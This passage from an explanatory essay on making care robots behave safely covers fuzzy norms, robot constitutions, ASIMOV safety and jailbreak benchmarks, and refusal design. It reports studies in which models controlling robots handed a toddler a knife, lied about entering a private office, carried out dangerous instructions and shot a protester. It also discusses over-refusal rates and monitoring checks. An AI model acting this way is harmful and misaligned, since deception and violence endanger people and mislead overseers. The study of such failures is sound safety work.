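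*Fuzzy rules* deal with the many social conditions that hold only partly. In fuzzy logic, a statement such as "these two people are in conversation" can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, instead of only true or false. Two people who exchange a remark every minute over a crossword might be in conversation to degree 0.4. The 0.4 is a degree of truth rather than a probability, because the robot may know exactly what they are doing. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, by Assadi and Inverardi, applies this approach to SLEEC rules.

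Suppose a robot has two rules: wait if people are talking, and serve the tea if it is getting cold. At four o'clock the first condition holds to degree 0.7 and the second to degree 0.2, so the robot waits. By ten past, the first is still at 0.7 but the second has risen to 0.8, so the robot serves the tea. No one had to set a deadline, but a designer still has to choose the curve that converts temperature into a degree of coldness, and that curve may not match how warm the resident likes her tea.

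### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmarks

With a language model, designers can write rules in plain English and let the model interpret them. Google DeepMind did this in AutoRT, a system for gathering training data with robots. Its "Robot Constitution", inspired by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, was a set of "safety-focused prompts", as OODA Loop reported. These included an instruction not to choose tasks that involve humans or animals. That rule is sensible for a robot practising with sponges in an office, but it would stop a care robot from serving anyone tea.

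*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark, which tests how well models judge such matters. It contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, based on real scenes and on hospitals' injury reports. Most adults would recognise the dangers, such as leaving a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, but nobody could list them all. The team also generated constitutions automatically from real-world data. The best result, 84.3% agreement with the benchmark's answers, came from using one of these constitutions rather than a human-written one or none.

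A second version of ASIMOV added generated images and videos in which a safe situation turns dangerous. In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic along with Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model that requests movements from a separate VLA. According to Parada, the benchmark measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests to the VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These abilities are closer to what a tea robot needs than judging written stories is. Google DeepMind's launch announcements give no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic and refer readers to a separate safety technical report.

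The company did publish scores for two other safety tests, which Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, reproduces:

| Model | Followed safety instructions | Human proximity (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

Google DeepMind ran these tests on its own models and its competitors', so an independent repeat would be useful. The older ER 1.6 did worse than general models not built for robots. Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. For an earlier generation of models, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warned that stopping near people was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Despite ER 2's scores, Google DeepMind's terms tell users not to use it for safety-critical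 work, such as healthcare.

In November 2026 the company added ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of prompts that disguise dangerous requests as routine ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that an earlier attack on robots, RoboPAIR, often had a 100% success rate. Press accounts of the new results differ. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) gives 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon on this test, against 82% for ER 2. But EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) notes that the company did not identify the 99.5% as a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, and UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8% and 73.5%. All of these are the company's own figures. Even 99.5% resistance may not stop a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would have a 63%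 chance of getting at least one dangerous request through.

### Does a model that judges well also act well?

Someone who can explain why a toddler shouldn't have a knife will normally not hand one over, but we can be much less sure of that with a language model. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always responded well to text descriptions of the situations, but did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in them. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

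Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the rates don't predict how often a robot would do this in a home. The comparison between text and robot is more useful, and they report that the models often failed to interpret their surroundings correctly. A writer who uses the word "toddler" in a scenario has already identified the child for the model, whereas a robot has to detect that the small person by the sofa is a toddler.

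Poor perception can't explain everything, though. In September 2026 the company Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which models controlled a real pair of robot arms and received openly dangerous instructions. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes the five tasks: stab a baby doll, put a can of compressed air on a burner, put a screwdriver in a toaster, place a power bank in a pot of water, and pour containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Each model had 20 trials per task. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 trials with the doll and no others. GPT-6 Astra refused only twice on safety grounds. Fable completed 34 of the 80 trials it attempted, and Astra completed 60 of 97.

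Fable thus refused arguably the least dangerous of the five tasks, since stabbing a doll injures nobody. It was also the only instruction that named a violent act and the only scene with a human-like target, so either feature may have prompted the refusals. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* notes that RoboHarm used one fixed wording per task and only five scenes. That is too few to estimate overall rates, but enough to show that a model can refuse one alarming request and still carry out more dangerous ones.

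A robot can also do harm without being given a bad instruction. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, put models in control of a simulated robot that could shoot but whose only task was to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then went on with the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs, which some people might defend. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone, so such behaviour isn't inevitable, but a test of how well models refuse bad instructions would not have revealed it.

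The network that moves the arm can also cause harm after the planner has made the right decision. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores recordings of simulated robots against written safety conditions, such as limits on how hard a held object may press against the furniture. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that vision-language-action models that succeeded at over 90% of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes. In RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, 38–56% of successful runs broke at least one condition. The scenes had no people, and the conditions don't cover spilled liquids or heat damage, which are most of the risks in handling tea.

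*LEASH* (Huang, 2026) tests robots' decisions and movements together. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on physical robots. They cover refusing tasks, repairing plans, hazards during execution, planted instructions, and memory of earlier events. Six leading models generally had high rates of harm. Huang then added three checks, in which a separate model reviews the task, each action, and each step that can't be undone. Harm fell for all six models, and they largely kept their ability to complete tasks. Infobae reports a similar gain from a method in Gemini Robotics 2.5 that reviews the robot's reasoning as it acts. In Google DeepMind's own evaluations, safe completion of tasks rose by 43% when people were close by. Huang's check on irreversible steps seems especially suited to a care home, where a mistake could scald a resident.

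### When should the robot ask?

A robot can ask people for information that no designer had. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, explains when a robot gains by deferring to a person. Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that the resident would welcome being served now. Serving now is worth 6 if she would welcome it and −8 if she wouldn't, while waiting is worth 0.

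- Serve without asking: 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 8 = 0.4
- Ask, and serve only if she wants it: 0.6 × 6 = 3.6

Asking is worth up to 3.2, so the robot should ask if the question bothers her by less than that. But this assumes she answers truthfully. If she is too polite to say no, the robot serves every time, and the expected value falls back to 0.4, minus the bother of the question. A robot that is already certain expects to gain nothing from asking, even if it is wrong.

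The robot's uncertainty therefore has to be accurate. A language model may assign probabilities to its options, but these may not match how often the options are right. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this with *conformal prediction*. People first label the right choice in a set of example scenes. The program then calculates the model's error in each scene as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right choice.

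Suppose there are 99 scenes and the designer wants the right choice to be among the robot's candidates at least 90% of the time. The program sorts the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 0.75, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.25. In the lounge it might give 0.5 to waiting, 0.3 to serving quietly and 0.2 to going back to the kitchen. Two options pass, so it asks. If it gave 0.8 to waiting, only that option would pass and the robot would wait.

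The 90% guarantee holds only if new scenes come from the same source as the examples, so it doesn't carry over to a home with different habits. It is also an average. If one visit in ten brings bad news, the robot could include the right choice 95% of the time on ordinary visits and 45% of the time on sad ones, and still average 90%.

People don't always mind a robot's questions. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught concepts to a humanoid called Simon. They preferred the versions of Simon that asked questions to the one that only listened, and those versions also learned better. However, these people had come to teach a robot, while the resident has come to the lounge to see her visitor. If the robots ask a carer instead, twelve of them each asking ten one-minute questions a day would take up two hours of the carer's time,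 and the carer may have to walk to the lounge to find the answer.

### Saying no to a person

Robots should refuse some commands. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"*, proposed that a robot should accept a command only if it knows how to carry it out, is physically able to, can do so now given its other goals, is obliged to obey the speaker in this matter, and would break no norm by obeying. If the visitor tells the tea robot to take away the resident's walking frame, the command may fail the last two conditions. The robot can also explain its refusal by naming the condition that failed. In their demonstration, a small humanoid refused to walk off the edge of a table because it wasn't safe, then agreed when the person promised to catch it.

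How a robot words a refusal matters to the people who hear it. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, found that a refusal should be about as strong as the command is bad. A rebuke seems too harsh for a minor lapse, and a mild objection seems too weak for something terrible. Asking for clarification before refusing can also cause problems. If someone gives an unethical command that is also ambiguous, and the robot asks which of two objects they meant, the question implies that the robot would be willing to go ahead. In related experiments by Jackson and Williams, people who saw such exchanges afterwards judged the act more acceptable. So a robot should check whether it may do something before it asks for the details.

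Mild wording is also wise because most refusals will probably be mistakes. Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful, and the robot refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the others. In 1,000 commands it will refuse about 21 times, and about 20 of those refusals will be of reasonable requests. The robot could say "I can't give you this one, but I've asked Maria to come", which allows for the possibility that it is wrong.

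### Is mostly acceptable conduct enough?

Ali Minai argues in *Bounded Alignment* (2025) that we should base our expectations of safety for generally intelligent machines on the only general intelligence that exists so far, that of animals and especially humans. Nobody can guarantee how a person will behave, but upbringing, habit and other people's reactions keep most people within acceptable bounds most of the time, and society manages with that. On this view, mostly acceptable behaviour is also the most we should expect from a machine flexible enough to handle situations nobody foresaw.

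The position fits the evidence fairly well, since rewards, rules and questions each still allow some errors. It also fits much of what the tea robot does. The resident enjoys her nephew's company even though he sometimes talks over her visitors, and a robot that never risked interrupting would rarely come in.

The objection is that "mostly" is much less reassuring for robots than for people. A carer who misjudges thin tea makes the mistake in one home, and colleagues may notice. If a company installs the same network in 10,000 robots, all of them may make the same mistake in the same week. At 50 decisions per robot per day, an error rate of one in 1,000 means 500 unacceptable acts a day across the fleet. A robot may also lack people's reasons for restraint, such as shame or fear of losing their job. And we don't judge other machines this way, since a lift that mostly stops level with the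 floor would not pass inspection.

The objection is convincing for severe harms but much less so for bad manners. A designer could set strict limits to prevent scalds and choking, require a separate check before any step that can't be undone, and tolerate the occasional badly timed "excuse me". Someone would still have to decide which mistakes are severe, and that can depend on the circumstances. An interruption by a robot bringing tea is usually only a nuisance, but if a visitor has come to tell the resident that her sister has died, the resident may remember the interruption for the rest of her life.
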